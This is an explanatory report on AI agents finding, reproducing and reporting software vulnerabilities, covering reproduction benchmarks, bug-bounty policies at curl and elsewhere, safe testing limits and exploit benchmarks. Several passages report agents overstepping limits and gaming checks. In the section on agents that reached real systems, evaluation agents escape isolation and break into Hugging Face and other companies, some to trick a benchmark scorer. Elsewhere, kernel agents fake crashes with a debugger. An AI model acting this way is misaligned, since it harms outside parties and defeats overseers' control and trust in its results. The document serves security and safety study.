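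Closed-source software is another obstacle, since a tester without the source code can't compile it with ASan, and a memory error may go unnoticed unless it crashes the program. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, search it for flaws, and test the suspected flaws against the original program. The last step is essential because a sanitizer report from a rebuilt reconstruction would show a fault in the reconstruction, which may contain mistakes that the original doesn't. They say this method found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, but none had been patched when they wrote, so outsiders could not check the claim.

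### When the evidence is a measurement

A side channel reveals a secret through an indirect effect, such as the time an operation takes. Suppose a server compares a password guess with the real password letter by letter and stops at the first difference. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is correct. The server still answers every guess correctly, so a tester has to measure the delay to detect the leak.

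The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the extra comparison takes 0.1 microseconds, while unrelated delays vary with a standard deviation of 10 microseconds. With *n* measurements of each guess, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 10√(2/*n*) microseconds. For the real difference to be three times that error, the tester needs

*n* = 2 × (3 × 10 / 0.1)² = 180,000

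measurements of each guess. On a different processor or a busier network the answer could be quite different. A measurable delay also doesn't show that an attacker could recover the whole password.

Ullah and colleagues faced a simpler version of this problem with denial-of-service flaws, where an input makes a program use too much time or memory. CVE-Genie's verifier required the program to take more than three seconds for one such flaw and to use more than 300 megabytes of memory for another. A real attack could pass the three-second check on a slow machine and fail it on a fast one. If a patch exists, running the same input on a patched build on the same machine would give a fairer comparison.

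### How often agents reproduce known vulnerabilities

Trying to reproduce known vulnerabilities measures how much a confirmation test misses, because a failure to reproduce one is nearly always the tester's fault. CVE-Genie tried to reproduce 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025 whose source code was public. One group of agents rebuilds the vulnerable software, another writes a PoC, and a third writes the verifier. After three rounds, it had reproduced 428, at an average cost of $2.77 per vulnerability.

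*Execution-State-Aware LLM Reasoning for Automated Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation* (Li, Che and colleagues, 2026) presents DrillAgent, which focuses on memory errors in C and C++. The agent receives the location of the flaw and, if available, the original sanitizer report. It compiles the program twice, once with a sanitizer and once with code that records which lines run. Using that record, it looks for an input that reaches the vulnerable function, then alters that input until the sanitizer reports the expected fault. DrillAgent reproduced 55 of 190 vulnerabilities with a budget of $1.50 per vulnerability.

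The last column of the table below shows what share of the claims that fail the test would be real in a hypothetical batch where half of all claims are real. It is calculated as if the system reproduced real flaws at the measured rate and never confirmed a false one.

| System | Known vulnerabilities | Reproduced | Share of failed claims that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Genie | 841 in many kinds of software | 50.9% | 33% |
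| DrillAgent | 190 memory errors | 28.9% | 42% |
| K-REPRO, one run | 76 Linux kernel flaws other than races | 64.5% | 26% |
| K-REPRO, one run | 24 Linux kernel races | 29.2% | 41% |
| ReproBench, best of three attempts | 30 flaws in device firmware | 5.3% | 49% |

A failed attempt to reproduce a claimed firmware flaw would lower the probability that the flaw is real only from 50% to 49%. Even for the kernel flaws that K-REPRO handled best, a quarter of the claims rejected this way would be real. If an agent could reproduce 90% of real flaws, that share would drop to 9%, and a failure would start to be useful evidence against a claim.

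The rates depend heavily on the task. *FORGE* (2026) cites a best result of 13% on 40 critical flaws in web applications and 77% for a system that handles JavaScript packages. Some of the figures also come from older models. CVE-Genie used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and DrillAgent used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The steep rise in CyberGym scores suggests that current models would do much better on memory errors when given a prepared build. The more recent ReproBench includes GPT-5.5, which succeeded on one of its 30 vulnerabilities.

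### Why the attempts fail

Many failures have little to do with the vulnerability. Of CVE-Genie's 413 failures, 198 ran out of time or money. *FORGE* adds that another 110 failed during setup and 52 because of errors in the virtual machine or the model, which leaves only 53 with other causes. Budgets also mattered in the DrillAgent study, where the general-purpose scaffold OpenHands reproduced 10% of a sample of 60 vulnerabilities when it could spend $1.50 on each and 30% when it had no limit.

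Other failures come from conditions scattered across the program. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in the multimedia software GPAC that can be triggered only with a valid video file divided into fragments. GPAC must then merge the fragments and compare two records in a mode that treats one type of record as another. OpenHands failed after 74 attempts, even without a spending limit. GPAC rejected some of its files as malformed, while others were valid but never reached the faulty comparison. Messages such as "invalid file" gave the agent little idea of which condition it had missed.

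An agent can also reach the right code and still fail to trigger a crash. Pu and colleagues examined the failed K-REPRO runs in which the agent had set breakpoints, which pause the kernel at chosen places. In all 29 such runs with the stronger model, execution reached a breakpoint, but the agent couldn't create the conditions for a crash. In four other cases, agents used the debugger to change the kernel's memory or call its functions directly, producing fake crashes that Pu and colleagues counted as failures.

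Whether K-REPRO reproduces a vulnerability also depends partly on chance. In a second run with the same model and settings, it reproduced seven vulnerabilities it had missed the first time and missed 11 it had reproduced. Together, the two runs reproduced 63 of the 100 vulnerabilities, and further attempts at the rest added only one more. Google's reward programme had collected all 100 because researchers had exploited them, so the 36 that K-REPRO never reproduced were also real.

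Finally, a verifier can reject a PoC that works. Ullah and colleagues checked 50 of CVE-Genie's successes and 50 of its failures by hand. All 50 successes were correct, but 12 of the failures contained a correct exploit that the system had rejected, mainly because the agent had not recorded enough evidence. If the sample is representative, about 99 of the 413 failures were actually successes, and the reproduction rate was about 63% rather than 51%.

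### How a strict gate changes what gets reported

When a gate confirms some types of vulnerability more easily than others, the confirmed findings misrepresent what the agents found. Race conditions made up 24% of the vulnerabilities K-REPRO attempted but only 12.5% of those it reproduced in its first run, so someone who saw only the reproduced ones would think race conditions were about half as common as they were.

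The distortion is probably larger between memory errors and logic bugs, because many gates rely on sanitizers. Grinstead told Help Net Security that Mozilla's filter works well if there is a clearly defined success condition. For memory errors that condition is an ASan report, and the pipeline prompts the agent to keep trying until it gets one. An agent that suspects a logic bug has no equivalent signal to work towards, so both the search and the gate favour memory errors.

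Memory errors made up only 3% of the 841 vulnerabilities in CVE-Genie's main test. Injection and similar flaws accounted for 29%, and missing or faulty permission and login checks for 11%. A gate that accepted only sanitizer reports of memory errors could have confirmed about 25 of them, however good its agents were. This limit matters less for browsers and operating systems, which consist largely of C and C++ code and where memory errors can be very serious. It matters more for web applications, such as Ghost, where the vulnerability that attackers exploited was an injection flaw.

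Adding other oracles reduces the distortion. A secret planted in a database could have confirmed the Ghost flaw, and a deletion test confirmed the one in Lunary. But each new oracle takes work to build and can confirm only some kinds of flaws. So a low count of confirmed logic bugs may mean that the software has few of them, or that nobody has built a test that could confirm them.

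## What should happen to findings that cannot be confirmed?

Every reporting gate leaves some findings unconfirmed, and whoever runs the gate has to decide what to do with them. Two hypothetical findings about the server that contains `read_name` illustrate the choice.

The first concerns a real authorization bug, the missing ownership check that lets anyone rename anyone else's account. An agent notices it while reading the code but can't start the server without a copy of the login service it needs, so the bug remains untested. The second concerns an overflow that doesn't exist. An agent claims that a 40-byte name overruns the array in the patched build. The length check rejects the agent's message, so no fault occurs, but the agent insists that some other input would work.

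A gate that records only "not confirmed" does not distinguish a finding whose test never ran from one whose test result counts against the claim. The written reports for the two findings could be equally convincing.

### Five options

| Option | Authorization bug (real) | Overflow (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the finding | The bug stays in the code | Nobody spends time on it |
| Hold it for more work | It waits until someone supplies the login service | It may wait for ever |
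| Send it to an expert | The expert confirms it on a working server | The expert finds the length check |
| Report it with a label stating the evidence | The maintainers can test it on their own server | The maintainers may spend time on it |
| Offer a fix instead of a proof | The maintainers add an ownership check | The maintainers get a second, useless length check |

The simplest option is to discard unconfirmed findings. The AI security-testing tool pwnkit does this by default, dropping any finding that its verifier could not reproduce, according to its *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). Pwnkit's developers had not yet submitted a report this way, so nobody knows how many real flaws the rule would discard.

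Cloudflare's "needs repro" category is an example of holding. Holding suits the authorization bug because reviewers can record exactly what is missing. But users remain exposed in the meantime, and a list of untested flaws would be useful to anyone who stole it. The invented overflow would never work, whatever a person supplied, so held findings need an expiry date or a limit on retries.

Expert review can be quick. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models for six hours to find a flaw in a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 installations. The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in administrator's browser send an unwanted command. Otto submitted it to Patchstack, which keeps a database of WordPress vulnerabilities, and had confirmation within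 24 hours. Because Patchstack reviewed the report, the plugin's developers did not have to work out whether a novice's finding was worth reading.

An outside expert can't settle every finding, though. In the 12 June 2026 issue of his email newsletter *Daniel's week*, Stenberg describes a week that an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. The engineer listed 22 issues, and when Stenberg wrote, the curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

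A verifier can label an unconfirmed finding and pass it on without hiding its weakness. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a guide for developers who use AI tools, requires an assistant to attempt a reproducer for every bug that isn't trivial. If it can't produce one, or can't build or test its fix, it has to say so explicitly. The label for the authorization bug might be "not run, login service unavailable", and the one for the overflow "ran 50 times on the current build, no fault". A maintainer could reasonably read the first report and skip the second. The verifier should write the label, because an agent might describe a failed test as a minor obstacle. Splunk's *AI scales bug bounty reports* describes a similar approach to incoming reports. Each ticket shows the evidence and its gaps beside the verdict. The system treats everything in the report as untrusted, so a reporter's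 text can't relax the rules.

A fix can be easier to check than a report. If an agent proposes a check that the sender owns the account, a maintainer can probably tell that it is needed, even if nobody has carried out the attack. But this leaves verification to the maintainer, and without a proof of concept there is no quick way to catch a patch that doesn't work. Agents' patches are often wrong even when they stop a known crash. An unnecessary patch, such as a redundant length check, would do little harm in itself, but someone might later record it as the fix for a vulnerability that never existed.

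### The argument over "no PoC, no report"

The best case for refusing every finding without a PoC is that the finder can test a claim with less effort than anyone else. The agent already has the code, the explanation and the tools, while a maintainer who receives only text has to start from nothing. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that building a reproducer used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "just a prompt or two". The rule also avoids arguments about who used AI or whether a reporter is honest, and it stops reports of invented overflows before any maintainer sees them.

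Without such a rule, an invented flaw can be catalogued as critical. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports on six advisories about the database SQLite that the security firm JFrog believes a language model wrote. The US National Vulnerability Database marked them critical, and Red Hat gave one the maximum score of 10.0 before lowering it to 7.6. One advisory described a patch to a file that had not changed between the two versions concerned. JFrog says this happened because no step in the system for cataloguing vulnerabilities requires a PoC.

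The strongest argument against the rule is that attackers don't have to follow it. Anyone with an account on the live server could exploit the authorization bug with a single message, but an honest finder who stays on a test machine can't test the claim that way. The rule therefore loses real flaws mainly in systems that are hard to copy, and these can be important systems. The loss is smaller if another finder with a better setup soon reports the same bug. That may happen often, because the kernel's security team sees several researchers find the same bug with AI, often on the same day. But this also means an attacker could find it just as easily.

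The disagreement depends largely on what share of unconfirmed findings are real. Suppose a maintainer is willing to spend ten hours checking findings to learn of one real vulnerability, and each check takes an hour. Unconfirmed findings are worth checking if at least 10% of them are real. The table shows the share of findings that would be real after a failed test, assuming the test never confirms a false claim. All the percentages are illustrative.

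| Share of claims that are real before the test | Test confirms 90% of real flaws | Test confirms 30% of real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| 15% | 1.7% | 11% |
| 50% | 9% | 41% |

If only one claim in twenty is real, the maintainer should refuse both kinds of unconfirmed finding. If half are real, "no PoC, no report" is still a sensible rule where the test confirms nearly every real vulnerability, as it might for memory errors in software that is easy to build, but it is a poor rule for authorization bugs in a system that few people can run. Maintainers of very widely used software might accept far more than ten hours of checking per vulnerability, so for them unconfirmed findings could be worth reading even if only 9% are real.

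A gate should therefore weigh a failed test by how often that test succeeds on real flaws of the same kind. It should discard the invented overflow after a reasonable number of attempts, but label the authorization bug as unconfirmed and pass it to a person to review.

### What happened at curl

curl has changed its policy several times since 2025 and published figures along the way. After six years of the project's bug bounty, Stenberg, in *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*, counted 520 reports. Of these, 78 were vulnerabilities, 104 were ordinary bugs and 11 were AI slop, his term for fabricated AI-written reports. The other 327, or 63%, were invalid in some other way. Most reports to curl were therefore wrong before many people used AI to write them.

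The slop then grew quickly. Willison (2025) quotes Stenberg's May 2025 announcement that curl would ask every reporter about AI use and instantly ban anyone who submitted slop. Stenberg added that the project had not yet seen one valid report made with AI help. The bans had little effect because a banned user can open another account, as LWN reports from one of his talks. Public shaming worked better than the bans, but still not well enough.

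curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* describes the reasoning, which was that payments had encouraged abuse, and the plan to take unpaid reports through GitHub instead. In March, Stenberg and his colleagues went back to HackerOne because GitHub had not been good enough for the purpose. From then on the reports were much better, and there were more of them.

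| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Fabricated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty | 15% | 20% | 2% |
| 2026, before the November scan | 15–16% in April | About 43% | Practically none since spring |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | One of 45 claims was completely wrong |

In his slides from 6 October, which include charts for September, Stenberg still describes the slop rate as low. If the April rate of confirmed vulnerabilities held for the year, about 58% of the 2026 reports described a real problem of some kind, compared with 35% in the bounty's first six years. Nearly all of the increase came from reports of ordinary bugs.

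The timing makes it doubtful that closing the bounty caused the rise in good reports at curl. On 4 February, Stenberg wrote that early data suggested the closure "may not make much difference", according to LWN. More capable models came out the same month. Developers from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they were seeing the same rise, which a change at curl can't explain. Ending the payments may still have discouraged some people from sending slop, but that effect can't be distinguished from the effect of better tools in these figures.

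In July 2026 the project went further and accepted no vulnerability reports. In a post collected with *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg writes that the month went "fine". The maintainers rested and caught up on other work, and no emergency arose. He adds that nobody knows yet whether attackers gained anything. The release whose development cycle included July fixed nine vulnerabilities, and the next one, after a shortened cycle, was due to fix 22. The pause probably delayed some reports, though the general increase could also explain the difference. One of the 22 was severe enough that the project brought the release forward by a few weeks. It was only the third curl flaw since 2021 to be rated high, and the project could easily have missed it under a policy of ignoring AI-assisted reports.

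### What other recipients require

The Linux kernel's written rules are close to "no PoC, no report". Its *Security bugs* document requires every security report to include a reproducer, because an issue nobody can reproduce "is not exploitable, thus it is not a security bug". This definition is too strong if one reporter's failure to reproduce an issue is enough to rule it out. K-REPRO, for example, never reproduced 36 kernel flaws that researchers had exploited.

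In practice the rules are more flexible. Under them, people should seriously question a report if an AI tool can't produce a working reproducer, but an assistant may give the reproducer "or its status". Under the same rules, reporters who are unsure whether something is a security issue should also send it privately, since the team would rather examine a doubtful report than miss a real vulnerability. The authorization bug could get through if the reporter stated the reproducer's status honestly. The team would probably ignore the invented overflow, because the reporter would have to admit that the test had failed.

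Kernel reporters must treat any bug found with AI as public, because others are likely to find it too. They should mention in the public report that a reproducer exists, but share it only if a maintainer asks. This protects users, but most readers of the report have to take the evidence on trust.

Google's open-source reward programme has been stricter. Its March change required "higher-quality proof (like OSS-Fuzz reproduction or a merged patch)" for certain tiers. CSO Online (2026) described the change as an end to AI-generated submissions, but the rule it quotes is about evidence. The finder of the authorization bug could have qualified with a merged patch, which is a fix rather than a proof. Google suspended the rewards about half a year later, so asking for proof evidently did not solve all of the programme's problems, although it may have reduced the number of bad reports.

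Google still pays for flaws in its browser, Chrome, but now bases the reward partly on the evidence submitted. SecurityWeek reports a base reward of $500 for a memory error, with multipliers for showing that an attacker could reach or exploit it. Some rewards are now a tenth of what they were, though Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google expects its total payments to rise in 2026. Paying by the strength of the evidence is a form of graded gate that discourages speculative reports without forbidding them.

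HackerOne runs reward programmes for many organizations, and its membership terms of 11 May bind everyone who submits reports there to its code of conduct (HackerOne, 2026). *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) summarizes the standard as valid reports with clear steps to reproduce the flaw and a demonstrated impact. The person who submits a report is responsible for it even if a tool wrote the draft. According to pwnkit, missing proofs of concept and invented web addresses count as misuse of AI, and the penalties are a final warning, then a 12-month suspension, then a permanent ban. An earlier rule in HackerOne's *Welcome, Hackbots* requires human experts to confirm an AI agent's findings before anyone submits them.

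GitHub's *Raising the bar* likewise welcomes AI-assisted findings that come with a working PoC, and holds the human researcher accountable for their accuracy.

The Node.js project chose to filter reports by the reporter's record instead of the evidence. It had received more than 30 reports in the month to 15 January, more than its security team could handle. The project's *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) sets a minimum for "signal", a HackerOne score based on how a person's earlier reports turned out. Since 19 February, researchers without a score have had to contact the security team through Slack instead of using the HackerOne form. This keeps out a lot of careless newcomers, but it would also turn away someone like Otto and let through an invented overflow from a reporter with a good record.

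HackerOne has published the most outcome data after curl. Lee reports that submissions in the third quarter of 2026 were 130% higher than a year earlier, and that HackerOne processed about 2.4 times as many reports in October as it had the previous October, so triage seems to have roughly kept up. Software agents now close almost half of all reports, mainly spam, duplicates and clear non-issues, and a person reviews the decision if the researcher comments. Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler verdicts, but HackerOne measured this itself.

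He also says the share of useful reports is improving, but gives no figure to compare with March's. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* reports that about a quarter of the 46,947 submissions that month were valid and exploitable. Even with a newer figure, it would be hard to attribute an improvement to the evidence rule, because HackerOne also introduced identity checks, automatic closures and extra staff within a few months of the new code.

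The rules at the kernel, GitHub and Node.js are based on argument and on what maintainers say they have seen. Tarreau, who added the kernel's section on AI in the patch *clarify requirements for AI-assisted reports*, says that reports typically meet the required quality when the reporter has verified both the issue and the fix. His observation is useful because he reads the reports, but reporters who verify their findings may simply be more careful in everything they do.

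### Who should do which part of the work?

Removing every false report would not return curl to its old workload. The project received just over one report a day in spring 2026. If 58% of those describe real problems, about four a week would remain. In 2024 it received between one and two reports a week, including false ones.

For each real problem, somebody still has to judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code, and, if it is a vulnerability, publish an advisory. A PoC mostly shortens the step before these, checking the claim. The later steps can be difficult even for people who know the software well. In the 18 April 2026 issue of *Daniel's week*, Stenberg describes confirming a vulnerability on a Friday and then deciding it was only a bug. Users also have more to do. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting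 for bugs* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, in which 21 organizations published about 1,500 high-severity and critical vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record.

The finder should run the test, because the finder decides how many claims to make. A finder who doesn't have to check claims has no reason to report only the 50 best candidates when the agent has produced 5,000. The finder should also compare each claim with the project's threat model. Maintainers have to settle the doubtful cases and write the threat model, but they only need to write it once. The kernel's rules require AI assistants to read its threat model before they report anything.

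Responsibility for duplicates is harder to assign. A finder can merge its own duplicates but can't see what other people have reported in private. Lee notes that programmes covering open-source code get especially large numbers of duplicates because several researchers scan the same repositories. curl now handles more reports in public so that outsiders can comment and propose fixes. This also lets a finder check whether a bug is already known before reporting it. But attackers can read about a flaw before users have the fix. That risk is easier to accept for the minor flaws that make up most of curl's reports than for a serious one.

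Finders should supply a tested fix when they can. According to the kernel's rules, even a wrong fix saves time because it helps the maintainers understand the bug. Google's *From finding to fixing* describes a version of OSS-Fuzz in which an AI agent called CodeMender writes a patch for each fault before the maintainers receive it. At curl the saving may be smaller. Stenberg says in his slides that reports rarely contain fixes, but that a fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem, so assessment is the slow part. Finders would help curl most by writing shorter reports and making a better case that the bug matters.

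Companies that use the software could pay for the work that only maintainers can do. Stenberg asks them to buy support contracts so that curl can employ more developers. The July pause was a small test of their interest. Paying customers kept their support while everyone else had to wait, but no new customers signed up.

A project can also ask for findings that no person has reviewed, as curl did when it joined Anthropic's scanning programme at the end of October. It is then fair to send them, provided that they come with their evidence and the project can leave the programme. But a maintainer who agrees doesn't know how many findings will arrive. Stenberg received 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in one email, and entered the 45 into the project's tracker over several days so that his colleagues wouldn't get them all at once. Many came with patches. A few patches were nearly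 right, but more often people had to write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he described the experience, and he was considering whether curl should stay in the programme if later batches were as trivial. Letting the project set a maximum batch size and a minimum severity when it enrolled would have made this easier for the team.

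## Can confirmation also limit what an agent does?

A reporting gate controls which findings leave the system, but not how the agent obtained them or what anyone does with them later. Suppose an agent has confirmed the overflow in the unpatched `read_name`. Its operator could let it report the flaw, change the code, or act on a server running the code. The passed test supports these three permissions to very different degrees.

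| Permission | What a passed test justifies | What else the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| To report | Asking a maintainer to spend time on the finding | A private channel to the right person and a comparison with the threat model |
| To change code | Proposing a patch | Tests of the patch itself and a maintainer's approval |
| To act on a running system | Nothing by itself | The owner's consent to this kind of test on this system, and technical limits that hold even if the agent ignores its instructions |

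Confirming a vulnerability, however accurately, does not authorise anyone to exploit it. The verifier works with a build, a PoC and an oracle, none of which contains information about who owns a particular server. A confirmed finding calls for more caution than an unconfirmed one, because a message that crashes the test copy will probably also crash a stranger's server running the same version.

An owner can still make confirmation one of its conditions for letting an agent act. A company might let its agent switch off a feature on the company's own servers only after a PoC has passed on a copy. The test prevents some unnecessary shutdowns, but the agent's authority to carry out the remaining ones comes from the company.

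### Triggering a fault without doing damage

To confirm a vulnerability by execution, an agent has to trigger it. If it does so on an isolated copy of the system, the consequences end when the tester deletes the copy. To be isolated, the copy needs invented user data, no working passwords for other systems and no connection to the internet. A test server that still sends real email or writes to the real database can cause damage outside the test.

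On a live server, the 41-byte message could disconnect every user or leave the server running with damaged memory. Even a test that damages nothing may show the tester private data. Testing live is most tempting when a system is hard to copy, as with the authorization bug, where the agent didn't have the login service.

Published rules for human researchers address this problem. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote for federal agencies in 2020, allows researchers to use an exploit only as far as needed to confirm that a vulnerability is present. They may not use it to extract data, keep access or move to other systems, and they may not run tests that impair access to a system. Any service that the adopting agency has not listed is out of scope. Researchers must stop and report once they confirm the flaw or come across sensitive data.

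The least harmful proof depends on the flaw. For the authorization bug, a tester can register two accounts and use one to rename the other, so no stranger's account changes. If a flaw exposes files, the owner can plant a canary for the tester to read instead of a customer's record. If it lets an attacker run commands, a command that prints the name of the current account is enough. The overflow can't be tested safely on a live server, because a successful test causes the damage. The tester should instead run the PoC on a copy and check only the version number on the live server. This is weaker evidence, since the operator may have patched the code without changing the version number, but the report can mention that limitation.

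An owner would learn more from a stronger exploit about the harm an attacker could do. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a benchmark that grades exploits for V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, on 16 capabilities in five tiers. The highest tier is running any code the attacker likes. A benchmark gives credit for getting as far as possible, but a tester working on a live system should stop at the weakest exploit that answers the owner's question and do any further work on a copy.

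An agent needs these limits in writing, and in more detail than a human researcher would. For a test of the authorization bug, they might look like this:

```
Target:      names-test.example, port 4000, nothing else
Accounts:    test-a and test-b
Allowed:     rename test-b while logged in as test-a
Not allowed: load tests, other accounts, other addresses
Limit:       one request per second, 100 in total
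Stop when:   the rename succeeds, or
             real user data appears, or
             the server slows down, or
             the target may not be the test server
Then:        keep the log and notify the owner
```

A firewall can restrict the agent to its target, a proxy can count the requests, and the server can refuse every login except the two test accounts. The stopping rules are harder to enforce because some depend on the agent detecting signs that it should stop. A separate monitor should watch for the same signs and be able to cut the connection. If the agent is unsure whether a system is in scope, it should treat it as out of scope, as the CISA template does with unlisted services.

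### How much a PoC helps an attacker

A PoC that convinces a maintainer also gives a head start to anyone who wants to attack users before they install the patch. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures how far AI agents can get from that starting point. The benchmark contains 898 vulnerabilities that developers have already patched: 520 in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the vulnerability and a PoC, but by default not the patch. The agent must turn the PoC into an exploit that runs code with privileges it shouldn't have.

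The target runs on a separate machine and contains a flag, a freshly generated secret that the agent can't read by any legitimate means. Capturing the flag shows that the agent broke in, but not how, so other agents read the record of the attempt and judge whether the agent used the intended vulnerability. The researchers labelled 58 attempts by hand. One of the two judges agreed with every label, and the other agreed with 56.

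The agents had two hours per task, with standard defences switched off. The researchers then repeated the successful attacks with the defences switched on. The table shows four of the seven agents, and its last column totals the results for the three kinds of software.

| Model | Captured the flag | Used the intended vulnerability | Still succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
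| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview turned about one PoC in six into a full exploit without defences, and about one in 20 with them. These results are from May and allowed a single attempt per task. Extra time helped, and with six hours per task it reached 204 full exploits. Every agent received the PoC, so the results don't measure how much harder the work would have been without one.

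One case suggests that a PoC can be useful to an attacker even when it looks harmless. A fuzzer had found a five-line script that stopped a debugging version of V8 but caused only an ordinary error message in the released version. GPT-5.4 took 71 minutes and $15.80 to work out how to use the script to take control of the released version with the defences switched off. It failed with them on. A maintainer who saw only the error message might well have considered the script safe to publish.

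The benchmark also shows that assigning an agent a specific vulnerability only weakly restrains what it attacks. GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 flags through a vulnerability other than the assigned one. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw nearby. Sometimes it concluded that the assigned vulnerability was not exploitable and searched for a new one. This does no harm in the benchmark, because the whole target exists for the agent to attack. The judges see an unintended attack only afterwards, so they can refuse credit for it but can't prevent it.

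### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several of its own models, with reduced safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The environment was meant to be highly isolated, with network access only for installing software packages, according to the company's first account of the incident, published on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The agents used that exception to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that they obtained limited private data there and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

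The flaws the agents exploited were real, and some were zero-days, so they would have qualified as findings under a reporting gate. But nobody had given the agents permission to attack either company's systems.

Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was probably outside the scope of the task, but the attack continued. A scope set only in the instructions therefore works only if the agent chooses to respect it. The isolation had failed long before the attack, when OpenAI staff saw an agent reach the internet in late May. The people who handled a related incident on 5 July didn't understand the significance of the earlier escape, and the evaluations resumed after repairs.

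The agents also had no good way to give up. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Anthropic's bug-finding agents are allowed to finish by stating that they found nothing. A similar option might have reduced the pressure to look elsewhere, though OpenAI has not reported testing this.

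*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The inquiry found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick it. Keeping the verifier out of an agent's reach therefore matters for safety as well as accuracy, because an agent may cause harm elsewhere while it looks for a way to pass.

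OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, agents gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations. The agents' task was to find a flag on a fictional company's network. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where to look. The agents did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular.

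| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A real company with the same name as the fictional one, including several hundred rows of its database | Recognized this and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | 15 systems that ran a malicious package it had published, one of them at a security company whose infrastructure it then entered | Considered the possibility and talked itself out of it |
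| An internal research model, one run | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had been able to contact had noticed anything. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and it has an obvious interest in that reading. The open connection supports that reading, but the runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real do not. The newest model behaved better, but it still compromised a third party's system before it stopped. Anthropic cautions against reading too much into the improvement, since these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

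Anthropic thinks that a prompt stating clearly which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That is plausible for agents that believed everything they could reach was part of the exercise. But clear instructions wouldn't be enough in general, because some of OpenAI's agents understood that they were leaving the task and continued. Agents that do this need to be isolated, though neither instructions nor isolation would have changed whether any of the agents' findings were true.

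Both companies had also switched off some of the safeguards that protect their public products, which left isolation as the main defence. ExploitGym tested the effect of such safeguards by turning OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5. The filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the agent had used any tools, and none of the remaining attempts made progress towards an exploit.

Other incidents have come to light since. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that between July and October, four AI companies disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorized actions during training or evaluation, about half of which reached an outside party. The author, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, writes that three US agencies issued guidance on such incidents in mid-October. He objects that the guidance mainly addresses organisations that train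 or test agents, although none of the outside victims was doing either.

### Protecting a PoC until users have the patch

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they believed it stored solutions to their tasks, and some copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. A collection of working exploits is likely to attract human attackers because it also holds something they want. A finder should therefore encrypt PoCs, keep them apart from written reports, and give access only to people who reproduce or fix the flaws. Agents that work on other tasks shouldn't be able to read the collection either.

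Delaying publication gives maintainers time to write a patch. Wang, Schiller and colleagues say that if their benchmark reveals an unknown vulnerability, they will withhold the material until a patch is available or the usual 90 days have passed. But the deadline can pass before a patch exists, and a released patch protects only the users who install it. A delay also works only while nobody else can work out the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues into working exploits, so open-source projects need to patch and release faster. The patch is itself a clue, because anyone who sees a new line comparing `n` with the size of `name` knows what to send to an unpatched server.

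Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a finder's claims. A hash commitment partly solves this. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code, and nobody can feasibly construct a different document with the same code. The finder publishes the code now and the document later, and anyone can then recompute the code to check that the document hasn't changed. If the document were as short as "overflow in `read_name`", an outsider could hash likely guesses until one matched, so a careful finder adds a long random string before hashing.

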